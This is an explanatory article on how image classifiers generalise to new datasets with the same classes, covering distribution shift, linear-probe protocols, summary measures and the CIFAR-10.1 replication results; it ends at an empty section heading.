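# How image classifiers generalise to new datasets that share their training classes

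## What is a test set with the same classes but different images?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers build one by feeding labelled pictures to a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights, and changing the weights until the outputs match the labels. They then measure its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, on a test set of pictures not used in training. The test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures, so a high score doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on pictures from elsewhere.

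We can learn more about a classifier by testing it on a second dataset that contains the same kinds of object but was gathered by someone else. The standard example is a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested on STL-10, which has nearly the same classes but takes its photographs from another source. Networks often do well on this test. How much we can conclude from this depends on how the two datasets differ, and datasets can differ in several separate ways.

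### Features and the classifier head

A neural network is a stack of layers. The first layer receives the image's pixels, and each later layer computes new numbers from the outputs of earlier layers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The numbers a layer outputs for an image are the image's features at that layer. The last layer, the classifier head, turns the features of the layer before it (the penultimate layer) into a prediction.

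Write h(x) for the penultimate features of an image x. For every class k the head holds a list of weights w_k and a single number b_k, and it computes the score

s_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k.

The prediction is the class with the highest score. Because the scores are linear in the features, the head can only separate classes with flat boundaries. The earlier layers have to do everything else, including producing similar features for a cat on a sofa and a cat in a tree.

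Older systems kept the feature extractor and the classification head separate. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) introduced STL-10 in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They first learned a feature mapping from unlabelled image patches, then trained a linear classifier on the features of labelled images. With very few labelled examples from STL-10, accuracy was 31.8% using raw pixels and 51.5% using the learned features. A deep network normally learns both parts together, but either can cause it to fail on a new dataset. The features may no longer separate the classes, or they may still separate them but the head's boundaries are in the wrong place.

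### What can change between two datasets

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats a dataset as a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting image x together with label y. Nobody can write this distribution down for photographs, so in practice it stands for the process behind the dataset: where the pictures came from, what search words found them, and who selected them and how. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it was collected from the same source and by the same procedure as the training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if either differs.

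The joint distribution of images x and classes y is P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y), where P(y) is the frequency of each class and P(x | y) is the distribution of images within each class.

A change in P(x | y) means that the cats look different, for example because the new images show other breeds or rooms, come from another camera, or are drawings instead of photographs. Most of the literature calls this "covariate shift", but defines the term by splitting the joint distribution into P(x) and P(y | x) instead. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. This definition covers the different-looking cats, since they are still labelled as cats, but it is too broad. If every image has one clear label, adding more cats to a dataset also changes P(x) and leaves P(y | x) alone,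 although no cat looks any different. The split into class frequencies, P(y), and images given the class, P(x | y), is therefore more useful for comparing datasets.

When only the class frequencies P(y) change, the classifier's accuracy on each class stays the same, but its overall accuracy weights the classes differently. Suppose it labels 95% of cats and 75% of dogs correctly. It scores 85% on a test set with equal numbers of each, and 93% on one with nine cats to every dog. This is usually called "label shift", and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term in roughly this sense, for the effects of curation such as reweighting the classes. Yang and colleagues, however, use it for the arrival of new classes, so its meaning needs checking in every paper. Class frequencies hardly matter for the datasets below, because their makers collected equal numbers of labelled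 images per class.

Finally, the set of classes can change, which most authors call semantic shift. A CIFAR-10 network has no output for "monkey", so it must get every monkey wrong. Wang and colleagues define this case as a change in P(y | x) with P(x) fixed, but that doesn't fit the example well, since adding monkeys also adds new images and so changes P(x). Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in P(y) naturally causes a shift in P(x).

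A same-class test set is an OOD test set with the same, or nearly the same, classes as the training set but images from another source.

### Labelling an unfamiliar image, or flagging it

Two research literatures use the phrase "out-of-distribution" (OOD), with partly opposed aims. In OOD generalisation, a classifier should still label a cat "cat" when the image comes from an unfamiliar source. In OOD detection, it should flag foreign inputs, typically objects that belong to none of its classes, for which any label would be wrong. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) treats the two as separate enough to leave generalisation out of its scope.

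To test out-of-distribution detectors, Wang and colleagues train a network on CIFAR-10 and then show it images from six other datasets, including SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (scenes), none of which shares a class with CIFAR-10. A scoring rule gives each image a number, such as the largest probability that the network assigns to any class. A good detector scores the CIFAR-10 images higher than those from the other datasets. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image scores higher than a randomly chosen image from another dataset, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't measure whether the network labels images correctly.

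The aims of detecting change and generalising conflict when a network trained on CIFAR-10 sees an STL-10 photograph of a cat. A detector of any change should flag the image because it comes from a different dataset, but a classifier that generalises should label it as a cat because the class is familiar. Wang and colleagues propose a combined metric, Outlier-Aware Accuracy, to deal with this conflict. Standard testing of a CIFAR-10 network on STL-10 avoids it because the network must label every image and is scored only on whether the class is correct.

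### CIFAR-10 and its relatives

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. On the official download page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky lists 50,000 training and 10,000 test images and says that the classes do not overlap. Pickup trucks, for example, are in neither "automobile" nor "truck".

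The CIFAR-10 images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures gathered by entering roughly 75,000 nouns into internet search engines. Many of those pictures do not show what the noun names, so paid students filtered them for CIFAR-10. The students were told to keep photo-realistic pictures with one prominent object and to reject line drawings and cartoons. They could keep pictures with unusual viewpoints or cluttered backgrounds. The training images therefore have some variety of pose and setting but include practically no drawings.

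Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, repeated this process as faithfully as they could. They traced each CIFAR-10 image back to its search word in Tiny Images and took the 25 most common words in each class, which together account for more than 95% of the dataset. The most common word in the airplane class is "stealth_bomber", so a new airplane class full of airliners would have been a rather different test. One author then chose about 9,000 candidates, consulting the existing CIFAR-10 images for each word, and a second author removed the doubtful ones. The team sampled randomly from the remaining images to match the original mix of words, and removed near-duplicates, including those of images already in CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier on the new images until the collection was complete. The new test set, now known as CIFAR-10.1, has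 about 2,000 images.

Recht and colleagues tried to give CIFAR-10.1 the same distribution as the original CIFAR-10 test set. If they had succeeded, accuracy on the two sets would agree up to sampling error, which is about one percentage point either way for 2,000 images and a network that is right 90% of the time. Standard networks lost about eight points on the new set. Recht and colleagues doubt that years of tuning to the old test set explain the loss, because newer and better models lost less, and they conclude that the two sets have different distributions. Under the definitions above, CIFAR-10.1 counts as OOD because different people selected its images, although they drew them from the same source.

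Lu, Nott and colleagues made a second reproduction, described in *CIFAR 10.2*. They used Tiny Images again but with different annotators, and their dataset has 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Tiny Images was retracted over sensitive content, according to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page, so a third reproduction would be harder to make.

CINIC-10 also uses a different source of images, ImageNet, which is a much larger database of labelled photographs. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018), in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, matched groups of ImageNet categories to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They drew 21,000 images per class at random, shrank them to 32 pixels and added all of CIFAR-10, for a total of 270,000 images. They warn that the result is noisier than CIFAR-10 and less neatly centred, and that the deer class contains cows and goats.

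A network trained on CIFAR-10 has already seen some of the images in the CINIC-10 test set. The set's 90,000 images include 10,000 from the CIFAR-10 training set, as well as the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which compares thousands of classifiers on old and new test sets, avoids this overlap by using only the 70,000 images from ImageNet.

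STL-10 was originally designed as a benchmark for learning from unlabelled images, according to Stanford University's page for the dataset. It was inspired by CIFAR-10 but has a higher resolution of 96 by 96 pixels and fewer labelled examples. The copy of the description at Academic Torrents lists 500 training and 800 test images per class, plus 100,000 unlabelled ones, and gives ImageNet as the source. Nine of the ten classes match CIFAR-10, but STL-10 has monkey where CIFAR-10 has frog.

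Testing a CIFAR-10 network on STL-10 requires making the two datasets compatible. *Deep Discriminative Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) does this in the common way, by shrinking the STL-10 images to 32×32 pixels and removing the frog class from CIFAR-10 and the monkey class from STL-10. The shrinking discards eight-ninths of the pixels and removes the most obvious difference between the datasets, which is image size. Miller and colleagues pool all the labelled STL-10 images of the nine shared classes, 1,300 from each, for a test set of 11,700.

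### ImageNet and its variants

ImageNet is a training set in its own right. The version in common use has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and several test sets have grown up around it:

- ImageNet-V2 is a reproduction of the original test set, in the same spirit as CIFAR-10.1.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 of the classes, such as paintings, cartoons, sculptures and toys.
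- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50, a standard network, got wrong.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a wide range of scenes, poses and lighting, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

### Two axes

Wang and colleagues plot semantic shift on a horizontal axis and covariate shift on a vertical one. Datasets can be plotted in the same way, with distance between classes on one axis and distance between images on the other. Three more datasets can be compared with CIFAR-10 in this way. CIFAR-10-C consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, each applied at five strengths. CIFAR-10G (Evans, 2021) has stylised images in the CIFAR-10 categories. CIFAR-100 comes from Tiny Images, as CIFAR-10 does, but its 100 classes are different from CIFAR-10's.

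| Test set for a CIFAR-10 network | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | same | same source and procedure |
| CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 | same | same source, new selection |
| CINIC-10, ImageNet part | same, loosely matched | new source, shrunken photographs |
| STL-10 without monkeys | nine of the ten | new source, shrunken photographs |
| CIFAR-10-C | same | original test images with artificial damage |
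| CIFAR-10G | same | stylised images |
| CIFAR-100 | all different | same source and procedure |
| SVHN | all different (digits) | house numbers from Google Street View |

CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 almost only in its classes, and some of these are close to CIFAR-10's. For example, it includes pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 leaves out. CIFAR-10G has the same classes as CIFAR-10 and differs only in its images. SVHN differs in both, so an out-of-distribution detector can easily distinguish it from CIFAR-10, but testing a CIFAR-10 classifier on it is meaningless.

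Neither axis comes with a ruler. For classes, one would want a taxonomy that puts pickup trucks nearer to trucks than to frogs, and Wang and colleagues prefer ImageNet to CIFAR for this reason, since ImageNet's classes sit in an explicit hierarchy. For images, theory offers a bound. If D and D′ are the old and new distributions, then for any classifier f

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one event. Miller and colleagues note that such bounds leave room for a wide range of outcomes unless d is small. With photographs it seldom will be. If any rule at all can reliably tell which collection an image came from, d is close to 1, and the bound then allows almost any accuracy on the new set.

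Deciding how much a dataset's images differ from the training images is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and judgements vary. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* (2019) describes the objects in STL-10 as "only slightly different from CIFAR-10". Darlow and colleagues compared the colour intensities of CIFAR-10 with those of their shrunken ImageNet images and found them very similar, though not identical. *Deep Discriminative Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, however, suggests that large variation within CIFAR-10 and STL-10 may be why its method worked less well with few labels on those datasets than on handwritten digits.

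Still, the images in all these same-class test sets are colour photographs of everyday objects, labelled or checked by people, at the same 32-pixel resolution. The change in images is small compared with a switch from photographs to sketches, and the classes barely change. However, a difference that looks small to a person may be large for a network. Standard networks lost those eight points on CIFAR-10.1 even though it is about as close to CIFAR-10 as careful people could make it.

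## How is transfer measured with a frozen network?

Standard networks lost eight points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and the drop could come from the features or the head. To find out which, researchers freeze the network's weights and fit a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, to its features. A probe fitted on labels from the old dataset measures something quite different from one fitted on labels from the new dataset, but papers report both as "OOD accuracy".

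### Three protocols

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a network trained on CIFAR-10 transfers to STL-10. She shrinks the STL-10 images to 32 × 32 pixels and removes the monkey images, because CIFAR-10 has no monkey class.

The simplest protocol keeps the original head. The tester runs every STL-10 test image through the network, takes the class with the highest score and counts how often it matches the label. The tester uses the STL-10 labels only for scoring. The result is the accuracy a user would get by deploying the unmodified classifier on the new images. The head still has a frog output, but the test contains no frogs. The tester must either count every "frog" prediction as a mistake or ignore that output, which can raise the accuracy but never lower it.

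A source-trained probe replaces the network's head with a linear classifier trained only on CIFAR-10. The tester picks a layer, records its features for the CIFAR-10 training images, fits the classifier to those features and their labels, and applies it to STL-10. The probe tests whether class boundaries fitted to CIFAR-10 still separate the classes in STL-10. It can be fitted at any layer, whereas the original head works only on the penultimate features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses this protocol on ten shifts, including CIFAR-10 to STL-10.

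A source-trained probe at the penultimate layer resembles the original head, since both are linear and learn from the same labels, but the two can still differ. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) refitted the last layer on the original training set. It was more accurate than the original head on all three datasets where they made this comparison, though they did not establish why.

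For a target-trained probe, the tester fits a linear classifier to the frozen features of labelled training images from the new dataset, such as STL-10, and scores it on that dataset's test images. This tests whether the features contain enough information for a linear classifier to recover the classes. Because the probe learns its classes from the new dataset, it also works on datasets with entirely different classes, where the other two protocols do not apply. In *The Tunnel Effect*, for example, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) probed CIFAR-10 networks on ten classes from CIFAR-100.

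| Protocol | Labels used for fitting | Labels used for scoring | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | source | target | How accurate is the classifier if nobody adjusts it? |
| Source-trained probe | source | target | Do boundaries drawn on this layer's source features still hold? |
| Target-trained probe | target | target, other images | Can any linear classifier find the classes in these features? |

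Papers use different names for the source-trained and target-trained versions. Uselis and Oh call them "zero-shot" and "few-shot". Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, call them source and target linear probes and fit both to the same features. They treat the target probe's accuracy as a ceiling and use how far the source probe falls below it to measure how imperfectly the boundaries transfer.

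The network must stay frozen for these measurements to reflect the features it already has. Fine-tuning, the common alternative, continues training in every layer. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning gave higher average ID accuracy than linear probing (85% against 83%) but lower OOD accuracy (59% against 66%). They attribute the lower OOD accuracy to fine-tuning distorting the features, so the accuracy of a fine-tuned network is a poor guide to the features it started with.

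### Fitting a probe

Write h_ℓ(x) for the features of image x at layer ℓ. With its own weights w_k and offsets b_k, the probe computes a score s_k(x) for each class from these features, exactly as a classifier head does, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(s_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x)).

Given n labelled images (x_i, y_i), the tester chooses the weights and offsets that minimise

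L(W, b) = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_{y_i}(x_i) + λ Σ_k ‖w_k‖².

The first term is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct classes. The second term penalises large weights, with a strength set by λ. This method is called regularised logistic regression. Since only W and b can change, the problem is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Two people who fit the same probe to the same features, and let the fitting finish, should therefore get the same accuracy, which isn't guaranteed when training a deep network.

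Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. The tester can use one set of probes for the old dataset and another for the new one to see at which layer the two curves diverge. Masarczyk and colleagues, for instance, study the "tunnel", a stretch of late layers that compress the features. They place its start at the layer where the probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy on the training classes.

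Early layers output too many numbers for this to work directly. A first convolutional layer might produce 64 values at each of 32 × 32 positions, or 65,536 features per image, which is more than the number of training images in CIFAR-10. Testers therefore pool the features by averaging them over positions. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) averages convolutional features over a 2 × 2 grid of regions, which would leave 256 numbers in this example. For vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute features for each patch, it averages over all the patches. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of where to probe, also averages over all the patches.

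Pooling discards most of the information about where things are in the image, which may affect early layers more than late ones. A low score at an early layer is therefore partly due to pooling. The number of features also differs between layers, although Uselis and Oh report similar findings when they control for it.

Some testers avoid fitting weights. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new image the majority label among the labelled images whose features are closest to its own. Those labelled images can come from the old dataset or the new one, so the distinction between source and target applies here too. Testers can also use k-means, which sorts images into a chosen number of clusters without using labels, and then compare the clusters with the true classes.

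Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, compared a linear probe with nearest neighbours and k-means clustering. They fine-tuned six networks on 15 classes of CIFAR-100, then examined how well each layer separated five kinds of flower left out of the fine-tuning. In one network, Swin, a linear probe labelled 67% of the flowers correctly at its best layer. But on average only 24% of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, compared with about 20% by chance, and the k-means clusters barely matched the true classes.

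The probe does better because it learns from labels and can ignore features that don't matter, whereas plain distance counts every feature equally. The methods agreed more on which layer was best, picking the same one in most cases, although that layer came early in some networks and last in others.

### When the clusters rotate

A small example shows how far the protocols can disagree. Suppose each image has two features. In the old dataset, the cats and dogs fill discs of radius 1, centred at (3, 0) for cats and (−3, 0) for dogs. A linear classifier fitted to these images puts its boundary on the vertical axis, labels everything to the right "cat", and classifies them all correctly.

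In the new dataset the network turns the whole arrangement by 90 degrees, so the cats lie around (0, 3) and the dogs around (0, −3). The old boundary now cuts both discs in half, putting half of each class on the wrong side, so accuracy is 50%, which is chance. A source-trained probe does no better, because it learns the same boundary from the same images. A target-trained probe learns the horizontal axis as its boundary and scores 100%.

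The old classifier's accuracy depends strongly on the angle of rotation. Up to about 70 degrees, both discs stay entirely on their own sides of the old boundary, so the old classifier still classifies every image correctly. At 180 degrees it gets every image wrong. The target-trained probe scores 100% at every angle because the two classes are always equally easy to separate. Its score measures the information available in the features and does not predict how well a deployed classifier would use them.

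Unlabelled images from the new dataset would solve only part of the problem, because they would reveal two clusters, one above the other, but not which one holds the cats. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a related case in which a few labelled target images are enough to determine which of two feature maps to use, but no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data is.

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) produced something similar with real networks in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* Each image joins a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the training set, a 0 always accompanies an automobile and a 1 always accompanies an airplane, so a classifier can succeed by reading the digit alone. In the new dataset, the pairing is random and the task is to name the vehicle. The team froze several networks and fitted one probe on the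 old images and another on the new ones. Some of the networks were self-supervised, meaning they were trained without labels to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same picture.

| | Source-trained probe, old images | Source-trained probe, new images | Target-trained probe, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated discs | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Self-supervised networks (average of three) | 99.8% | 51.3% | 86.1% |
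| Supervised network | 99.1% | 50.7% | 51.5% |

Both kinds of network fail completely on the new images when tested with the source-trained probe, but the target-trained probe shows that they fail for different reasons. The self-supervised features still distinguish automobiles from airplanes, but the source-trained probe relies on the digit. A linear classifier can barely tell automobiles from airplanes using the supervised network's features, so no new head would help.

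Shi and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let acc_S and acc_T be accuracy on the source and target datasets, and let c_S and c_T be the source-trained and target-trained probes. The total loss of accuracy then splits into two parts:

acc_S(c_S) − acc_T(c_S) = [acc_T(c_T) − acc_T(c_S)] + [acc_S(c_S) − acc_T(c_T)].

The first bracket, called linear head bias, is the part that a new head can recover. It is 34.8 points for the self-supervised networks and 0.8 for the supervised one. The second bracket is the part that remains, which is 13.7 points for the self-supervised networks and 47.6 for the supervised one. This second figure calls for some caution because it compares accuracies on two different datasets. If the new images are harder, or the new dataset has fewer labelled images for fitting, it grows even though the features are no worse.

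Researchers disagree about how much of the problem usually lies in the head. *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) cites studies in which retraining only the last layer on target data already gave excellent results, and suggests that the bottleneck is how to weight the features, not how to learn them. But when Garg and colleagues pretrained networks on unlabelled images from both datasets, the accuracy of target-trained probes rose by about 14 points on average across eight shifts, including CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, so there was evidently still a good deal to gain from better features. I don't think either position can be right for networks in general, because the two kinds of network behaved so differently in the digit experiment.

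### Three summary measures

Probing every layer of a network on several datasets produces many accuracies. *Towards Better Understanding of Domain Shift on Linear-Probed Visual Foundation Models* says that most studies of linear probes under shift reduce them to a single accuracy, which gives little insight into how the features represent the shift. Harun and colleagues propose three measures that use more of the curve of accuracy across layers. They calculate all three with target-trained probes on the new dataset.

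The first is the percentage of OOD performance retained,

r = 100 × (a_p / a_m),

where a_p is the probe's OOD accuracy at the penultimate layer and a_m is its accuracy at the best layer. If the penultimate layer is the best one, r is 100.

The second is the Pearson correlation between the two layer curves. With x_ℓ and y_ℓ for the ID and OOD accuracy at layer ℓ, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages over the layers,

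ρ = Σ_ℓ (x_ℓ − x̄)(y_ℓ − ȳ) / √(Σ_ℓ (x_ℓ − x̄)² · Σ_ℓ (y_ℓ − ȳ)²).

It is close to 1 when ID and OOD accuracy rise and fall together across layers, and lower when OOD accuracy declines in layers where ID accuracy is still rising.

The third, ID/OOD alignment, multiplies the two accuracies after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

A = (α_id − c_id) × (α_ood − c_ood),

where α is an accuracy and c the accuracy of guessing, both between 0 and 1.

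Suppose a network has five layers before its head and is tested on two datasets of ten classes each. The ID accuracies are 40, 60, 80, 90 and 95%, and the OOD accuracies are 30, 50, 60, 55 and 45%. Then r = 100 × 45/60 = 75, ρ is about 0.67, and A at the penultimate layer is 0.85 × 0.35, or about 0.30. If every OOD accuracy were halved, the network would be much worse on the new dataset, but r and ρ would stay the same and only A would fall, to about 0.11.

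This happens with real networks too. Harun and colleagues trained two small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes and probed them on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. One network was trained on 32-pixel images without augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images), and the other on 224-pixel images with augmentation. Both have r = 90.5, but the first labels 35.6% of the flowers correctly and has an alignment score of 0.12, while the second labels 60.9% correctly and has a score of 0.36.

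The measure r can be higher for a network that is less accurate on the new dataset. On STL-10, a transformer trained on 32-pixel images without augmentation retains 98.9% of its best accuracy, while a 17-layer convolutional network trained on images of the same size with augmentation retains only 93.3%. But the transformer's accuracy is 60.6% and the convolutional network's is 74.4%, so the convolutional network provides better features for STL-10.

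Plots often hide this too, because authors normalise each curve by dividing it by its highest value, so every curve peaks at 1 however low the actual accuracy. On such a plot, the flower curves of the two transformers would both peak at 1 and end at 0.905. Harun and colleagues normalise the curves in their main text to compare datasets of different difficulty, which is reasonable for finding where in the network accuracy declines. Their appendix gives the actual accuracies.

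The choice of measure can change a conclusion. To compare networks trained at different image sizes, Harun and colleagues use an effect size that is 0 when neither group tends to score higher and 1 when every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. Increasing the image size from 32 to 224 pixels has a small effect on r (0.198) and a large effect on alignment (0.625). Harun and colleagues suggest that dividing by the best OOD accuracy hides the benefit of larger images.

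Alignment has weaknesses too. A network that is 90 points above chance on the old dataset and 40 on the new one scores 0.36, the same as a network that is 60 points above chance on both. Unlike alignment, r is not corrected for guessing. If accuracy on a ten-class dataset falls from 20% at the best layer to 10% at the penultimate layer, r is 50, although the probe at the penultimate layer is no better than chance. Any of these measures is safest to read alongside the plain accuracies.

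### What else changes the numbers

The accuracy of a target-trained probe depends on how many labelled images the tester has. STL-10 has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so a target-trained probe on it may fall well short of the true ceiling. Small samples can also distort comparisons between layers. On photographs of celebrities, Uselis and Oh found that the best earlier layer beat the penultimate layer by 6.3 points when they fitted the probes on all the available target images, and by 27 points when they used 3% of them or fewer. On CIFAR-10-C, however, cutting the sample to a quarter reduced the lead from 6.3 points to 3.6, so there is no simple correction for sample size.

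Not all of a probe's accuracy comes from the network. Coates and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to raw STL-10 pixels, and it scored well above the 10% expected from guessing. A probe on pixels, or on an untrained network of the same design, is therefore a useful baseline.

The penalty λ matters most for features that vary little. Suppose one feature takes the values 1 and −1 for two classes, and another takes 0.01 and −0.01. Both separate the classes perfectly, but to produce the same scores the second needs a weight 100 times as large, which adds 10,000 times as much to the penalty. A strong penalty can therefore make information seem to be missing when it is present in features that vary little. This is a particular risk in late layers, where training may have shrunk every difference that does not help with the original classes. Odonnat and colleagues reduce the problem by standardising,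 which means rescaling every feature to the same spread, before they fit the probe. Harun and colleagues set the penalty to zero for convolutional networks and to a small value for transformers, so they compare the two families using slightly different probes.

Image size affects both the network and the test. A network trained on 32-pixel images learns to recognise cats that are about 30 pixels wide, but in an STL-10 image at its full 96 pixels, the cat would be three times that size. Harun and colleagues avoid this mismatch by resizing every test image to the resolution of the training images, so networks trained at different resolutions are tested on different versions of the images. Their 17-layer convolutional network, trained without augmentation, scores 60.4% on STL-10 at 32 pixels and 77.9% at 224. Some of this gain may come from better features, and some must come from the detail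 that shrinking removes from the test images, but it is unclear from the two scores alone how much each contributes.

The best layer depends on the protocol. Uselis and Oh also used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. With target-trained probes, the last two layers before the head scored 94.0% and 93.9%. With source-trained probes, the earlier of the two scored 86.7% and the penultimate layer 79.4%. The penultimate features still held the information, but the boundaries learned from the source images transferred less well. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds that the best position within a transformer layer depends on the size of the shift.

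Target labels can influence the result through the choice of layer. Uselis and Oh fit their "zero-shot" probes on source images only, but they pick the best layer using labelled images from the new distribution. Odonnat and colleagues call the gains from their best positions "oracle" gains because they need the test results to find those positions. Such figures show how well a layer could perform if the tester already knew which one to use. A tester without target labels must fix the layer in advance or choose it on source images, which is how Garg and colleagues choose their training settings, and will often end up with a worse layer.

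## How accurate is an unchanged classifier on new images of the same classes?

Recht and colleagues tested 30 unchanged classifiers on CIFAR-10.1. Most were deep networks whose code other groups had published, ranging from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to the best designs of 2018. They ran two common designs, VGG and ResNet, in two implementations each, in case the result depended on the software library. They also tested older classifiers that fit a linear layer on randomly chosen image filters.

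Every classifier was less accurate on the new test set than on the original. The accuracy of a ResNet with 110 layers fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to newer networks, including the one in the last row below.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, no augmentation | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 |
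| Random filters with a linear layer | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

The drop shrinks as the original accuracy rises. In percentages, the 2019 results lie close to the line

acc_new = 1.69 × acc_old − 72.7,

so an extra point on the old test set goes with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. The ranking hardly changes either. In the 2018 comparison, no classifier moved by more than four places. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, improved a Wide ResNet by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1.

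### Why accuracy falls on a careful copy

Let acc_old and acc_new be the accuracies measured on the two test sets, and acc_D and acc_D′ the accuracies on the distributions behind them. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

acc_old − acc_new = (acc_old − acc_D) + (acc_D − acc_D′) + (acc_D′ − acc_new).

The first bracket is the advantage researchers gained by tuning their designs to the old test images. The second is the effect of a change in distribution. The third is sampling error, which is too small to explain drops of this size.

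The smaller losses of newer networks gave Recht and colleagues one reason to doubt that tuning was the cause, and cross-validation gave them another. They retrained three networks five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set and training on everything else. A VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out images, compared with 93.0% on the official test set. If its design had been tuned to the official test images, it should have scored lower on the held-out ones.

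They tried several further explanations:

- *Near-duplicates.* About 800 of the old test images closely resemble a training image, and most classifiers get nearly all of these right. If a network scores 93% overall and 100% on those 800, it scores 92.4% on the rest, so the duplicates account for less than one point.
- *Settings.* A search over the learning rate and two other settings of a VGG network raised its accuracy on the new images only from 85.25% to 85.84%.
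- *Bad images.* The team looked at the new images that most classifiers got wrong and found that people could recognise all of them.
- *Unfamiliar images.* They added half of the new images to the training set and tested on the other half. Accuracy was 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another, compared with 84.9% without the extra images.

Recht and colleagues interpret the last result as evidence against a large shift, but the evidence is weak. The 1,010 added images made up only 2% of the enlarged training set, and the sampling error on the remaining 1,011 images is about two percentage points either way.

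That leaves a small change in distribution, and they illustrate how one could produce such a regular drop. Suppose that every classifier makes κ times as many errors on hard images as on easy ones. If its error rate on easy images is e, and hard images make up a share p of the old test set and q of the new one, its two error rates are

(1 − p + pκ)e and (1 − q + qκ)e.

In a model that Recht and colleagues offer only as an illustration, every classifier's error rate grows by the same factor on the new images. If each classifier is κ = 10 times as likely to misclassify a hard image as an easy one, raising the share of hard images from 10% to 30% roughly doubles every error rate and leaves the ranking unchanged. The measured factors varied, from 1.7 for AlexNet to 2.3 for ResNet-110 and 2.8 for the PyramidNet. The best networks lost the fewest percentage points but had the largest relative increase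 in errors.

The ImageNet replication gives more direct evidence that image difficulty affects accuracy. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs. Like the original makers, they took the images from Flickr, kept to a similar upload period, and hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to select them. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 points, and the best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The slope of new accuracy against original accuracy was 1.11. When the team included only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. A classifier's score can therefore change by more than ten points depending on how annotators choose among correctly labelled photographs.

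Miller and colleagues conclude that the drop comes partly from training on CIFAR-10 and partly from the copies being harder for current methods. They tested networks trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, restricting predictions to the ImageNet classes that match CIFAR-10's. Such training should not favour CIFAR-10 over a copy of it. These networks were still less accurate on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, but the gap was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues note that people do about equally well on the original and the copies.

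### Accuracy on the line

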